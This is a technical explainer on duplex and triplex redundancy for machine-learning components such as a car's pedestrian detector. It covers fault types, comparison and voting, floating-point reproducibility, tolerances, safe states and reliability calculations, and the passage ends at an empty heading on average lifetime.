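# Spatial and temporal redundancy for machine-learning components: duplex and triplex designs and what they cost

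## What are redundancy, duplex and triplex, and which faults are they meant to handle?

A pedestrian detector in a car is a learned model, usually a neural network, that takes camera images and returns a list of boxes, one around each person in view. Other software uses the list to decide whether to brake. A missing box can leave a person in the car's path, and a box around empty road can make the car brake hard in front of the traffic behind it. Engineers in aviation, spaceflight and the car industry have long protected components this important by running them two or three times and comparing the results.

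The general term for this is redundancy. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper on what it would take to certify learned components, calls an element redundant if removing it would not change the function the system performs. A second copy of the pedestrian detector fits this definition because the car drives the same way without it as long as nothing fails. An error-detecting code, which adds a few bits to stored data to reveal corruption, also fits, as does a monitor that checks whether the boxes are plausible. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the deliberate replication of critical elements. The wider definition suits learned models better because a full copy of a large network takes a lot of computing resources, and several of the protections that need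 fewer resources are not copies.

### Two copies, three copies and the time available

In a duplex, two copies of the detector receive the same image and a comparator checks whether their outputs match. The designer has to decide how close two lists of boxes must be to count as a match. A mismatch means that at least one copy is wrong, but it does not show which. The system therefore normally fails safe, which means it gives up the function and moves to a state that is safe without it, for instance by braking to a stop. Engineers also call this arrangement dual modular redundancy (DMR), or 2-out-of-2 when both copies must agree before any output goes through. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026), who present *SafeDSE*, a tool that chooses safety architectures and assigns them to processors, note that their 2-of-2 pair is "1oo2" in the notation of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional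 safety. That notation counts how many channels are enough to trigger the safe reaction, which here is one.

A triplex adds a third copy and replaces the comparator with a voter, which passes on the majority result. This design is usually called triple modular redundancy (TMR) or 2-out-of-3. If one copy misses a pedestrian but the other two detect them, the voter still outputs the bounding box. The system is fail-operational, meaning that it continues to deliver its function after a failure. Designers rarely use more than three copies. Five can tolerate more faults, but Flad and colleagues judge that the extra hardware and more complex voter often bring diminishing returns. They also point out that a single voter can bring down the whole system when it fails, unless it checks itself or is also replicated.

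Fail-operational behaviour does not require three identical copies. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes an architecture for automated vehicles with two independent perception paths, one that uses AI models and a simpler backup that does not. When a monitor detects that some of the AI models are inconsistent, the system drops them from the vote. When another monitor detects objects unlike those in the training data, the system switches to the backup path. The vehicle loses some performance but can still perceive its surroundings, whereas a purely fail-safe design would start emergency braking.

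With spatial redundancy, copies run on separate hardware, such as two chips that process the same image in parallel. With temporal redundancy, they run one after another on the same hardware, such as one chip that processes an image twice. Spatial redundancy needs more hardware and power, and temporal redundancy takes more time. Either can supply two results for a comparison or three for a vote. Flad and colleagues use a "mixed" category for designs that combine spatial and temporal redundancy.

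"Separate hardware" is a matter of degree. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki treat all the processor cores on one card as a single fault containment region, because they share a power supply and a clock. Two copies on neighbouring cores of that card have some protection against a defect in one core but none against a failing power supply, which is why several safety patterns in *SafeDSE* require different cards.

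Any redundant design must detect a fault and react to it within the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI). Texas Instruments, in safety documentation for one of its microcontrollers, follows the automotive standard ISO 26262 in defining this as the time for which a fault can be present before a hazardous event occurs. *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022), an experimental study of object detectors, used about half a second, or 15 images at 30 images per second, as the critical time for reacting to a persistent false object. That figure was chosen for the experiment and not derived from a standard, but it gives a sense of scale. If a duplex waited for three mismatching images in a row (100 milliseconds) and the brakes then needed another 300 milliseconds to respond, 100 milliseconds would remain. A scheme that runs the network twice on one chip must fit the second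 run into the same interval. Setting the interval is also difficult. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify the interval and divide it up, but offers very little guidance on how.

### Where triplication came from

Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) proposed feeding the same information into several identical machines and taking the majority's result as true. He showed that this can hold errors down only if the basic voting component errs in fewer than one case in six, and he called his first construction impractical because it roughly tripled the number of parts with every added layer of logic. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (1962), Lyons and Vanderkulk applied voting to computers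 for space and military use. Von Neumann had dealt with transient failures. Lyons and Vanderkulk calculated for permanent ones and remarked that the same techniques help against both. In one of their examples, splitting a computer into 67 modules, triplicating each module and adding voters raises its chance of surviving its mission from 37 to 95 percent, at 3.2 times the original size. Both this calculation and von Neumann's analysis of the favourable case assume that failures are independent. That assumption was a reasonable starting point for relays and vacuum tubes, but for several copies of one trained network it holds for some kinds of faults and fails completely for others.

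### Transient faults, permanent faults and model errors

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the point at which the service goes wrong. In the pedestrian detector, a damaged memory cell is a fault, the wrong number it puts into the network's calculation is an error, and the missing box is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because a network adds up thousands of numbers and a small change in one of them often leaves the boxes where they were.

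A transient fault is a temporary hardware disturbance. Cosmic particles are a frequent cause, according to *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024), and *AFarePart* (2025), a study of neural-network accelerators, adds voltage noise, timing violations and electromagnetic interference. The typical effect is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. A bit flip can affect an activation (an intermediate result that the network discards after each image) or a weight (a learned number that the network uses for every image). This difference matters for temporal redundancy because a flipped activation disappears with the image, while a flipped weight stays in memory after the disturbance has passed, until something corrects or reloads it.

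To measure the damage one flipped bit can do, Qutub and colleagues injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into three common object detectors and compared the results with fault-free runs. Between 0.4 and 1.8 percent of images came out wrong after a flip in an activation, and between 1.5 and 4.2 percent after a flip in a weight. These rates assume that a flip has occurred and don't measure how often flips occur. In the corrupted images from one standard set of photographs, activation faults in the detector YOLOv3 produced 333 false boxes on average and removed 42 percent of the correct ones. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, gained no false boxes but lost between a quarter and a third of the real objects. The worst cases came from flips in the exponent of a floating-point number, which can make a small value extremely large. Many accelerators, as *AFarePart* describes, compute with 8-bit integers,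 which have no exponent, so these figures may not apply to them.

Most of these faults gave no warning. Some flips produce an infinity or a "not a number" value, which software can easily catch. The others cause silent data corruption, a wrong result without any crash or error signal. Comparing copies is most useful for detecting these errors.

Permanent faults are hardware defects that last until repair and affect every computation that uses the damaged part. Qutub and colleagues modelled them as bits stuck at one value and ran YOLOv3 on a driving sequence of 126 images, with 1,000 such faults in activations and 1,000 in weights. They checked whether the resulting false objects would get past a simple tracker, which ignores anything that does not persist across most of 15 successive images. About 1.8 percent of the activation faults and 3 percent of the weight faults created false objects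 that lasted this long. When the stuck bit was the highest exponent bit of a weight, the probability rose to 96 percent and the false objects covered more than 81 percent of the image. A tracker can filter out errors confined to one image, which makes transient faults somewhat less dangerous, but it does not help against a defect that corrupts every image in the same way.

The third kind of problem is a model error, a wrong output from a learned model running on hardware that works correctly. Delseny and colleagues give an example that applies to the pedestrian detector. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Engineers can change the word to "person", but it is hard to define "person" precisely enough for a specification, so in practice much of the definition comes from the training images. If those images contain few wheelchairs,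 the detector may miss the people who use them. A second copy has the same weights, so it misses the same people. In a duplex, the comparator accepts the two lists because they match, and in a triplex, all three copies vote for the wrong answer. This is a common-mode failure, in which several copies fail in the same way at once.

The table shows which kinds of trouble identical copies can reveal, in cases where the trouble changes the output.

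| Kind of trouble | Identical copies on separate hardware | Same model repeated on the same hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Transient hardware fault | Yes. The disturbance normally reaches one copy only. | Usually. The disturbance has normally passed before the second run. No, if it has corrupted a stored weight that both runs read. |
| Permanent hardware fault | Yes. Only one copy uses the damaged part. | Usually not. Both runs use the damaged part and give the same wrong result. |
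| Model error | No. The copies produce the same wrong output. | No. The runs produce the same wrong output. |

The entry for permanent faults on the same hardware includes "usually" because a chip can sometimes route the second run through different circuits. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's tool makes a similar distinction for a checker, a second program that tests whether the main program's output is plausible. The checker counts as protection against random hardware faults in the main program's core only if it runs on a different core. On the same core, it can still catch systematic faults, meaning faults of design, because it uses a different algorithm. Their model also leaves out design faults that reappear in every version of the software, because they hold that only diverse development can deal with them. The missing wheelchairs are such a fault, since every network trained on those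 images is likely to inherit the gap.

### What the DEEL white paper says about duplex and triplex

According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny et al.), from the DEEL research programme, two components are enough where safety is the concern, because the system can detect an error and switch to a safe state. Where the function must also remain available, three components let the system keep operating, and it may then exclude the faulty component or restore it to a correct state.

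Delseny and colleagues see two difficulties in applying redundancy to learned models. The first is that it needs more computing resources or computation time. In work on robots and cars, *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) calls parallel redundancy vital for safe perception and adds that it typically brings computing and synchronization overhead. The second is common-mode faults, which affect all the copies. Making the copies dissimilar, for example by training them on different data, can help, but engineers tend to use machine learning where no other method performs as well, so a second, truly different solution is hard to find. Estimating how many faults two different models still share is even harder, and Delseny and colleagues list it among the open challenges.

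The white paper deals mainly with two causes of model error in operation: conditions that differ from those in training, and adversarial inputs, which an attacker has designed to fool the model. A duplex or triplex of identical copies can protect against a failing chip but not against these errors, so the paper soon turns from replication to dissimilar models and to monitors that check whether an input resembles the training data. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) likewise starts from the concern that deep learning models give imperfect predictions for many reasons, and it calls for a mechanism that detects unreliable outputs and keeps the system in a safe state.

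Much of the engineering literature on redundant neural networks is about hardware faults. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes a satellite AI accelerator that can switch redundancy on. Its tests simulated 100,000 faults per scenario in the chip's logic gates and counted how many led to a wrong result, a hang, a correction or no effect. *AFarePart* covers only transient bit flips and leaves permanent defects to structural protection. A good result in either study would not show whether a network handles a person in a wheelchair correctly. A few designs address both hardware faults and model mistakes. *NAPER* (Rajagede and Santriaji, 2025) protects against bit flips in memory by using several different models instead of identical copies, and reports accuracy 4.2 percent higher than with strategies based on triplication. Because the models differ, they can also correct some of one another's ordinary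 mistakes.

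## How does a duplex stop safely, and how does a triplex keep running?

A duplex or triplex repeats the same cycle for every camera image, about 30 times a second for the pedestrian detector. Running the network is only one step. The extra copies are of little use unless the system also gives them the right input, collects their results on time and reacts correctly to a mismatch.

### The duplex cycle

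The system first delivers the same image to both copies. If one copy processes frame 100 and the other frame 101, a person stepping out from behind a van may appear in only one list, and the comparator will report a fault even though both copies are healthy.

*Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms* (Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2019) describes the cycle for a car computer in which a graphics processor (GPU) does the heavy computing and a small, well-protected microcontroller supervises it. The microcontroller sets up two independent runs and gives each its own copy of the input. Sharing one copy would save memory, but a bit flip in it could then reach both runs and produce two matching wrong results unless the GPU's memory had error-correcting codes, which it may not have. The GPU computes both results and sends them back, and the microcontroller compares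 them. The comparison does not catch a bad image from the camera, because both runs start from the same bad data.

The two results may arrive at different times. Doran, Ielpo and colleagues (2021), in *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures*, expected that even two similar networks would need synchronising, and their preliminary measurements suggested the same. In lockstep, the tightest arrangement, the copies run in parallel and stay synchronised throughout. *Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024), a survey, lists time-triggered protocols, clock synchronisation and a global time reference as ways to keep copies synchronised. In a looser arrangement, the comparator stores the first result and waits for the second until a deadline, after which it treats the missing result as a mismatch. The deadline prevents a crashed copy from blocking the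 output indefinitely, but if it is too short, the car will stop when a healthy copy is slow.

The system holds back its output until it has compared the two lists. If they match, it releases one of them; otherwise it releases neither and triggers the safe state. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki call this failure mode "silent" because the pair delivers no output instead of a wrong one.

### Which copy is wrong?

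Suppose copy A lists a pedestrian and copy B does not. Either A's detection is false or B missed a real person, and the fault-injection experiments described earlier produced both kinds of error. Always using the longer list would protect pedestrians but would also make the car brake for every false detection.

After a mismatch, the system can run both copies again. If the new results match, the fault was probably transient and the system can release the output. If they still differ, the fault has persisted, as a flipped weight or a damaged circuit would. Both copies need to run again because if only the copy with a flipped weight did, it would repeat its error and the wrong answer would win a vote over the three results. Reloading the weights before the retry corrects the flipped weight. Flad and colleagues describe a processor design that normally runs two threads and starts a third only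 after a mismatch, which improves performance by 33 percent over always running three. Any retry uses up part of the fault-tolerant time interval.

Another option is to hold the last agreed value until the copies match again, as the comparator does in an encryption circuit that Flad and colleagues cite. For the detector, this would mean using the list from the previous frame, and a car at 130 km/h travels about 1.2 metres between frames. That may be tolerable for a frame or two, but with a permanent fault the car would keep driving on an increasingly outdated list.

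Self-diagnosis can show which copy to trust. One design in the same survey adds parity, a simple check on stored bits, to duplicated registers. When one register's parity is wrong, the circuit uses the other and overwrites the damaged one. A checksum over the network's weights could similarly show which copy of the detector to trust. These checks detect corrupted storage, but they can miss errors from a faulty multiplier because a wrong result can still have correct parity.

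One aviation design relies entirely on the primary function to detect its own failure, suspend itself and alert a backup. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found little evidence that perception software based on machine learning can do this. They also observe that a function that stops is usually easier to detect than one that keeps producing wrong values. Consistent with this, Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's catalogue of safety patterns restricts one two-copy design, in which the second copy takes over when the first stops, to functions with the lowest safety requirements or none.

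### The triplex cycle

A triplex needs the same care with input and timing as a duplex, but for three copies. *Voting Framework for Distributed Real-Time Ethernet based Dependable and Safe Systems* (Doran, 2020) divides the steps after that into four stages. The framework was designed for redundant industrial sensors, but it also applies to detectors. The system first checks whether each source is behaving properly, for example whether it answers on time. It then checks whether the data are plausible, which for the detector could mean rejecting a box that lies outside the image. Next it votes, and finally it checks whether the voted result is plausible. Doran's prototype read three laser distance sensors every 20 milliseconds and took the median.

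Outvoting a faulty copy, called masking, does not repair it, so the system also has to record which copy lost the vote and decide what to do with it.

Excluding a copy after a single lost vote would discard healthy hardware whenever a particle flips a bit, but waiting lets a faulty copy keep voting. Designers handle this trade-off differently. Flad and colleagues describe a railway interlocking system, which controls signals and points, in which three computers periodically compare results and any computer that disagrees is switched off automatically. In the flight-control architecture of *Generating Property-Directed Potential Invariants By Backward Analysis* (2013), a fault is confirmed only after it has lasted for enough consecutive time steps. Logic in each channel then determines whether that channel should take control of the actuator or mute itself. Doran's framework moves a misbehaving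 sensor to a "bad" list, from which it can return after a period of good behaviour. If it does not improve, it may be moved to an "unusable" list until maintenance staff deal with it.

A restarted copy has to rejoin the others at the right point. In one method that Flad and colleagues report, the restored module waits at a predefined checkpoint until the two healthy modules reach the same state, and all three then continue without interrupting service. Rejoining is easier for many neural networks than for other software. Doran and Reif (2020) point out in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* that neural classifiers generally keep no memory of earlier inputs, so a restarted copy can join in at the next image. A tracker that follows people from frame to frame does keep such a memory, so the system must copy it from a healthy unit.

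If the restart fails, the system continues with two copies, as a duplex. A second failure then causes a mismatch that it cannot resolve, so it has to go to a safe state. *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Avionic Systems* (2010) gives this loss of protection as the reason for using four channels in flight control, since a four-channel system is still a triplex after the first failure.

The second failure may also come before the system has excluded the first faulty copy. If the two faulty copies produce different errors, there are three different results and no majority. If they produce the same error, they outvote the healthy copy. How likely this is depends on how independent the copies are, which later sections discuss.

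### Why the voter has to be simple or protected

For a single bit, the majority of A, B and C is 1 when at least two of them are 1. Five logic gates can compute this, and an engineer can test all eight input combinations. When two copies are faulty, though, voting on each bit separately can produce a result that no copy computed. Suppose the correct result is 3, which is 011 in binary, and the faulty copies give 6 (110) and 5 (101). The bit-by-bit majority is 111, or 7. A word-level voter avoids this by comparing complete results and raising an error if no two match.

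A voter for lists of boxes is a larger piece of software because it must work out which boxes refer to the same person, apply thresholds and build an output list. A mistake in any of these steps affects the output even when all three copies work correctly. Alcaide and colleagues protect the comparison by running it on the microcontroller, whose processor cores work in lockstep. Another approach is to duplicate the voter. Flad and colleagues cite a self-checking voter with redundant internal copies that improved reliability by about 26 percent over a single unprotected one. The three-version pattern in Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's catalogue uses a single voter with no replica.

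With more than one voter, a faulty copy might send different lists to different voters, which could then reach different decisions even though they all work correctly. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, and *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Avionic Systems* states that a triplex does not inherently protect against it.

### Why healthy copies can give different numbers

Comparing outputs is harder because healthy copies do not always produce identical bits. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A neural network performs huge numbers of these additions, and a parallel processor splits them into groups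 that depend on its hardware and the task.

Separate runs can still give identical answers. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran large language models on separate GPUs of the same type and obtained identical bits as long as the software, number format and batch size (the number of inputs processed together) were the same. The only real source of run-to-run variation was "atomic" addition, in which parallel threads add to the same memory location in the order they arrive. Few modern inference programs still use it. The tests did not include object detectors, but they suggest that a duplex of two identical, carefully configured GPUs can often compare results bit for bit.

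The configuration has to match in every detail, though. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) explains that the same calculation can give different bits depending on whether the input is processed alone or in a batch, because the software library chooses a different kernel (the small program that carries out one operation). This could happen in a duplex if one chip processed the front camera's image alone and the other processed it in a batch with images from the side cameras. Using two different types of chip can cause the same problem. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that two GPU architectures are not guaranteed to use the same kernel. Designers who choose different hardware to avoid shared defects may therefore have to give up exact comparison.

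Engineers can force operations to run in a fixed order, but this sometimes slows the computation. For one small network on an H100 GPU, *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) measured 3.92 milliseconds per input with deterministic operations and 2.17 without. In Cankaya's results, the language models gave repeatable output without special settings, so this slowdown is not universal.

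Integer arithmetic also avoids the problem. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order makes no difference unless a sum exceeds the available range. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small image classifier on one processor with two different sets of kernels. In floating point, the outputs for all 1,000 images differed in their bits, although no predicted label changed. With 8-bit integers, all the outputs were identical. They also ran two larger integer networks on two different ARM processors and got identical results for 500 images each. They identify an exception on some x86 processors, where an instruction clips intermediate sums that grow too large. Exact comparison is therefore a realistic option for a detector that can run in 8-bit integers.

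### From small differences to different boxes

A difference in the fifth decimal place can change a detector's output, because the detector makes yes-or-no decisions. If the system reports a person whenever the score is at least 0.5, a copy that computes 0.50001 adds a box to its list and a copy that computes 0.49999 does not.

Another such decision comes at the end of processing. Detectors typically generate many overlapping candidate boxes for one person, and a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes those that overlap it heavily. Li (2025), in *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, found a case in which numerical differences within 0.00001 changed the order of the candidates and therefore the final boxes. Sorting by score and then by position on every machine restored agreement. This rule settles exact ties, but scores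 that differ by less than the rounding error could still change places.

Li also tested how far a tolerance helps. Two outputs counted as compatible if the largest difference between corresponding numbers stayed within

max |a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × max |b|,

where atol is a fixed allowance and rtol an allowance proportional to the size of the numbers. Li kept rtol at 0.00001 and made 168 comparisons between processors or software versions at each of four values of atol. At 0.000001, 120 comparisons passed. At 0.001, a thousand times looser, only 124 did. The remaining failures were evidently not small rounding differences, and Li attributes most of them to ordering in the final processing steps and to operations that some software supports only partly. A looser tolerance on the raw numbers would not have fixed these.

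### Comparing three boxes for one pedestrian

Exact voting accepts outputs only if they are identical. Tolerance-based voting treats outputs as equal if they differ by less than a set limit. Inexact voting constructs a new output from outputs that are close but not equal, for example by taking their average or median.

For boxes, the usual measure of closeness is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. For example, three copies might each draw a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high around the same pedestrian, all at the same height in the image. Copy A is healthy and places its box between horizontal positions 100 and 140. Copy B is also healthy, but rounding has made it keep a neighbouring candidate, from 102 to 142. A hardware fault has shifted copy C's box to 120–160.

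Boxes A and B share 38 × 100 = 3,800 pixels and together cover 4,200, so their IoU is 0.90. The IoU of A and C is 2,000 / 6,000 = 0.33, and that of B and C is 2,200 / 5,800 = 0.38. A voter that requires exact matches would find no majority, because all three boxes differ. If the voter allows a tolerance, the outcome depends on the IoU threshold.

| IoU required for a match | Matching boxes | Result of a 2-out-of-3 vote |
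|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | None | No majority, although A and B are healthy |
| 0.50 | A and B | Pedestrian reported, C outvoted |
| 0.35 | A and B, B and C | Depends on how the software groups the boxes |
| 0.30 | All three | Pedestrian reported, fault in C goes unnoticed |

In the row for 0.35, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. This cannot happen with exact comparison. Software that starts with C may group it with B and treat the healthy copy A as the one that disagrees.

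The voter also needs a rule for how many copies must support a box. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three rules for combining detectors. With a threshold of 0.5, the example has two groups, one with A and B and one with only C. The affirmative rule keeps every group, so it reports the pedestrian and a false second person. The unanimous rule keeps only groups that all three copies support, so it drops the pedestrian. The consensus rule keeps groups supported by at least half the copies, which gives the right answer here. In a duplex, however, half the copies is one copy, so the consensus rule would accept every box from either list and never detect a disagreement.

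Finally, the voter must output a single box. Averaging A and B gives 101–141. At the loosest threshold, averaging all three gives about 107–147, a shift of six pixels caused by the faulty copy, C. Taking the median of each coordinate gives 102–142 and keeps C's error out. A median needs three values, though, so it doesn't directly help when one copy has produced no box.

Averaging trajectories, the paths that a planning model proposes, can be dangerous. If one copy's path passes an obstacle on the left and another's passes it on the right, both paths may be safe even though their average leads straight into the obstacle. A voter for trajectories should therefore select one of the proposed paths.

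### How tight should the tolerance be?

A tight tolerance causes false alarms. At 30 images a second, a duplex makes 108,000 comparisons an hour. If one comparison in a million wrongly fails, the car will make an unnecessary safety stop about once every nine hours of driving. Requiring several mismatches in a row filters out isolated false alarms. It helps less when a disagreement lasts, such as when a distant pedestrian's score stays close to the threshold for a second or more.

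A loose tolerance lets errors go undetected, and an IoU threshold allows larger errors for larger boxes. A horizontal shift of 2 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.6 for a distant pedestrian 8 pixels wide, as does a shift of 50 pixels for a nearby pedestrian 200 pixels wide. Using one threshold for both could raise alarms over trivial differences far away while accepting a large error close to the car. A limit based on estimated road position, in metres, would be more relevant to braking. Li likewise recommends setting tolerances to suit the task.

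Doran and Reif found a similar trade-off with a single network that recognised handwritten digits. They accepted an answer only if its score beat the runner-up's by a required margin, and otherwise marked it as uncertain. Raising the margin led to slightly fewer wrong answers but more uncertain ones.

Designers can avoid much of this by comparing outputs bit for bit if the copies are identical and their results repeatable. Otherwise, it helps to compare the scores before the system applies its threshold. Scores of 0.50001 and 0.49999 are then treated as nearly equal, whereas after a threshold of 0.5 one becomes "person" and the other "no person".

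### A duplex needs a safe state it can reach

Stopping is a good response to a fault only if the system is safe once it has stopped. Doran and Reif describe a monitoring system that has to switch off a machine with 12,000 sensors within 10 microseconds. Once the power is off, the machine stays safe without further computing. They planned to use machine learning to predict failures early, and a wrong prediction would only lose production time. A duplex suits this kind of application well.

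A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres per second. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 4.5 seconds and 80 metres to stop. While braking, it still has to follow its lane and detect obstacles. If the duplex was its only means of perception and has stopped producing output, the car has to brake without detecting either. A stationary car on a motorway is also a hazard.

A conventional car can reach a safe state by handing control to the driver. Alcaide and colleagues argue that an automated car may not have this option, because nobody may be ready to take over. In their example, a well-protected but slow processor could detect that the GPU had failed but could not take over its work, so they conclude that the GPU itself has to meet the highest safety level. The alternative is a simpler backup, like the second perception path in *Connected Dependability Cage*, that perceives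 just enough to bring the car to a safe stop at the roadside when the duplex detects a fault.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop until it lands. Fenn and colleagues point out that a design in which a monitor merely disconnects a faulty function assumes that losing the function is of less concern. That may be true of a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, if they can also land without it. Designers add a backup for a function the aircraft cannot do without. Fenn and colleagues say that whether the backup must perform as well as the original or only allow the aircraft to "limp home" depends on the context.

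The safe state also affects the choice of tolerance. A false alarm on a production line halts output for a few minutes, whereas on a motorway it can cause a collision, so a tolerance that suits the production line may be far too tight for the motorway.

### Two self-checking pairs

Four copies can keep a function running without a majority vote. In what Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki call "dual 2-of-2", copies A and B form one duplex and copies C and D form another. Each pair compares its own results. As long as A and B match, their output controls the car. If they differ, both stop sending output, and the output of C and D takes over.

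The system doesn't need to identify which copy was wrong, because it stops using both copies in the pair. This loses a healthy copy along with the faulty one, but each pair needs only a comparator. The switch between the pairs must still be reliable, because the backup is useless if the switch stays on the silent pair. The second pair must also be running already or start quickly enough to deliver a result within the fault-tolerant time interval.

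After the first failure, the remaining pair can still detect another fault, but must then go silent too. A triplex also has a pair left after one failure, but it starts with three copies instead of four. Four copies under a common voter could keep running through a second failure, since they leave a triplex after the first and a duplex after the second, provided the system has time to exclude each faulty copy. The paired design needs no common voter and can keep the two pairs far apart.

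The benefit depends on where the copies run. If one circuit card holds A and C and another holds B and D, a failed power supply on the first card stops one copy in each pair, and both pairs go silent. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's separation rules for this pattern keep A apart from B, C apart from D, and the leading copies of the two pairs apart from each other. These rules still allow A and D to share one card and B and C another, with the same result. To survive the loss of any one card, the two pairs must have no card in common.

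## Does a third copy make a system safer, or only keep it running longer?

Engineers measure reliability and safety separately. Reliability is the probability that a system has delivered its function without interruption up to a given time, and safety is the probability that it has not failed dangerously by then. If a duplex detects a mismatch and the car stops safely, the loss of automated driving lowers reliability but not safety. A car that keeps driving with a wrong list of pedestrians still delivers its function but is dangerous. Availability is the probability that the function is ready at a given moment, and it equals reliability if nobody repairs the system.

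### The triplex formula

Let R be the probability that one copy works correctly throughout a mission, such as one drive or one flight. Suppose that the copies fail independently and that the voter never fails. The triplex then works if all three copies survive, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do. The probability that two particular copies survive and the third fails is R²(1 − R), and any of the three could be the one that fails. Adding up the cases gives

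R_TMR = R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

A triplex and a single copy are equally reliable only when the copy's reliability R is 0, 0.5 or 1. Between 0.5 and 1 the triplex is better. For example, copies with R = 0.9 give a triplex with a reliability of 0.972. Below 0.5 each copy is more likely to fail than to work, so a majority is even more likely to fail, and R = 0.4 gives only 0.352.

Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded from this formula that redundancy greatly helps equipment that is already reliable but can harm equipment that is not. Triplicating the whole computer in their example would have reduced its chance of survival from 37 to 31 percent, so they first split it into modules.

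If each copy fails with a small probability q, the triplex fails with probability of about 3q², because two copies must fail and there are three possible pairs. Making each copy ten times less likely to fail makes the triplex about a hundred times less likely to fail.

### A ten-hour drive

Suppose that each copy of the pedestrian detector, together with its hardware, fails at a constant rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours on average. A copy survives for t hours with probability R = e^(−λt), so it fails during a ten-hour drive with a probability of about 10⁻⁴. A duplex stops as soon as either copy fails, which has a probability of 1 − R², or about 2 × 10⁻⁴. A triplex loses its majority with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

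The table applies the same formulas to longer periods without repair.

| Operating time | One copy still works | Duplex still runs | Triplex still has a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.999997% |
| 5,000 hours | 95.1% | 90.5% | 99.3% |
| 35,000 hours | 70.5% | 49.7% | 79.0% |
| 100,000 hours | 36.8% | 13.5% | 30.6% |

The triplex's figure of 3 × 10⁻⁸ for ten hours leaves out failures of the voter. A single voter that failed at 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times less often than a copy, would fail during the drive with a probability of 10⁻⁵, more than 300 times the probability of losing the majority. With two voters, either of which is enough, the probability of losing both is 10⁻¹⁰. The figure also leaves out failures that affect several copies at once, which can make the true probability far higher.

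The calculation also assumes that all three copies work at the start. In the lecture slides *Reliable Hardware Design*, Bagchi warns that masking hides deteriorating hardware until enough faults accumulate to cause an error. If one copy failed last week and nobody noticed, the triplex starts the drive as a duplex. Its probability of losing the majority is then 2 × 10⁻⁴, more than 6,000 times higher than with three working copies. The triplex's advantage therefore depends on the record of lost votes.

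### Wrong outputs and needless stops

A duplex does worst in these figures, which describe how long each design keeps running, but it is the best at preventing wrong outputs. Two copies form only one pair that could fail together and agree on a wrong answer, whereas three copies form three such pairs. A duplex also stops at the first mismatch, while a triplex keeps running with a failed copy, and a second copy may fail in that time.

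The same choice arises with emergency shutdown switches in process plants. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains that an open circuit in such a switch shuts down the plant even though nothing is wrong with the process. If the switch's contacts weld shut, the failure is dangerous because the switch can't stop the plant when it should.

In a 1oo2 arrangement, the counterpart of a duplex, either switch can stop the plant. In 2oo2, both switches must act, which prevents most needless shutdowns but lets one welded switch block a necessary one. According to Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture*, a 2oo3 arrangement, in which any two of three switches can stop the plant, is three times as likely as 1oo2 to fail in an emergency and causes three times as many needless shutdowns as 2oo2. It is still much better than a single switch on both measures, and PTQ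 (2024), a refining-industry magazine, gives the same ranking.

For the car, the choice depends on how dangerous it is to stop. If every stop were safe, the duplex would be the safer design. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a last-resort emergency stop succeeds 85 percent of the time. At that rate, the probability that the duplex ends the ten-hour drive in a failed stop is 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.15 = 3 × 10⁻⁵. Even if every lost majority in the triplex led to an accident, the probability of an accident would be a thousand times lower than that.

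The break-even point is about one failed stop in 6,700. Above that rate, the third copy makes the car safer as well as keeping it running, as long as failures are independent. A car in fast traffic probably exceeds this rate, while a machine that is harmless once its power is off may well stay below it.

### Why the average lifetime misleads

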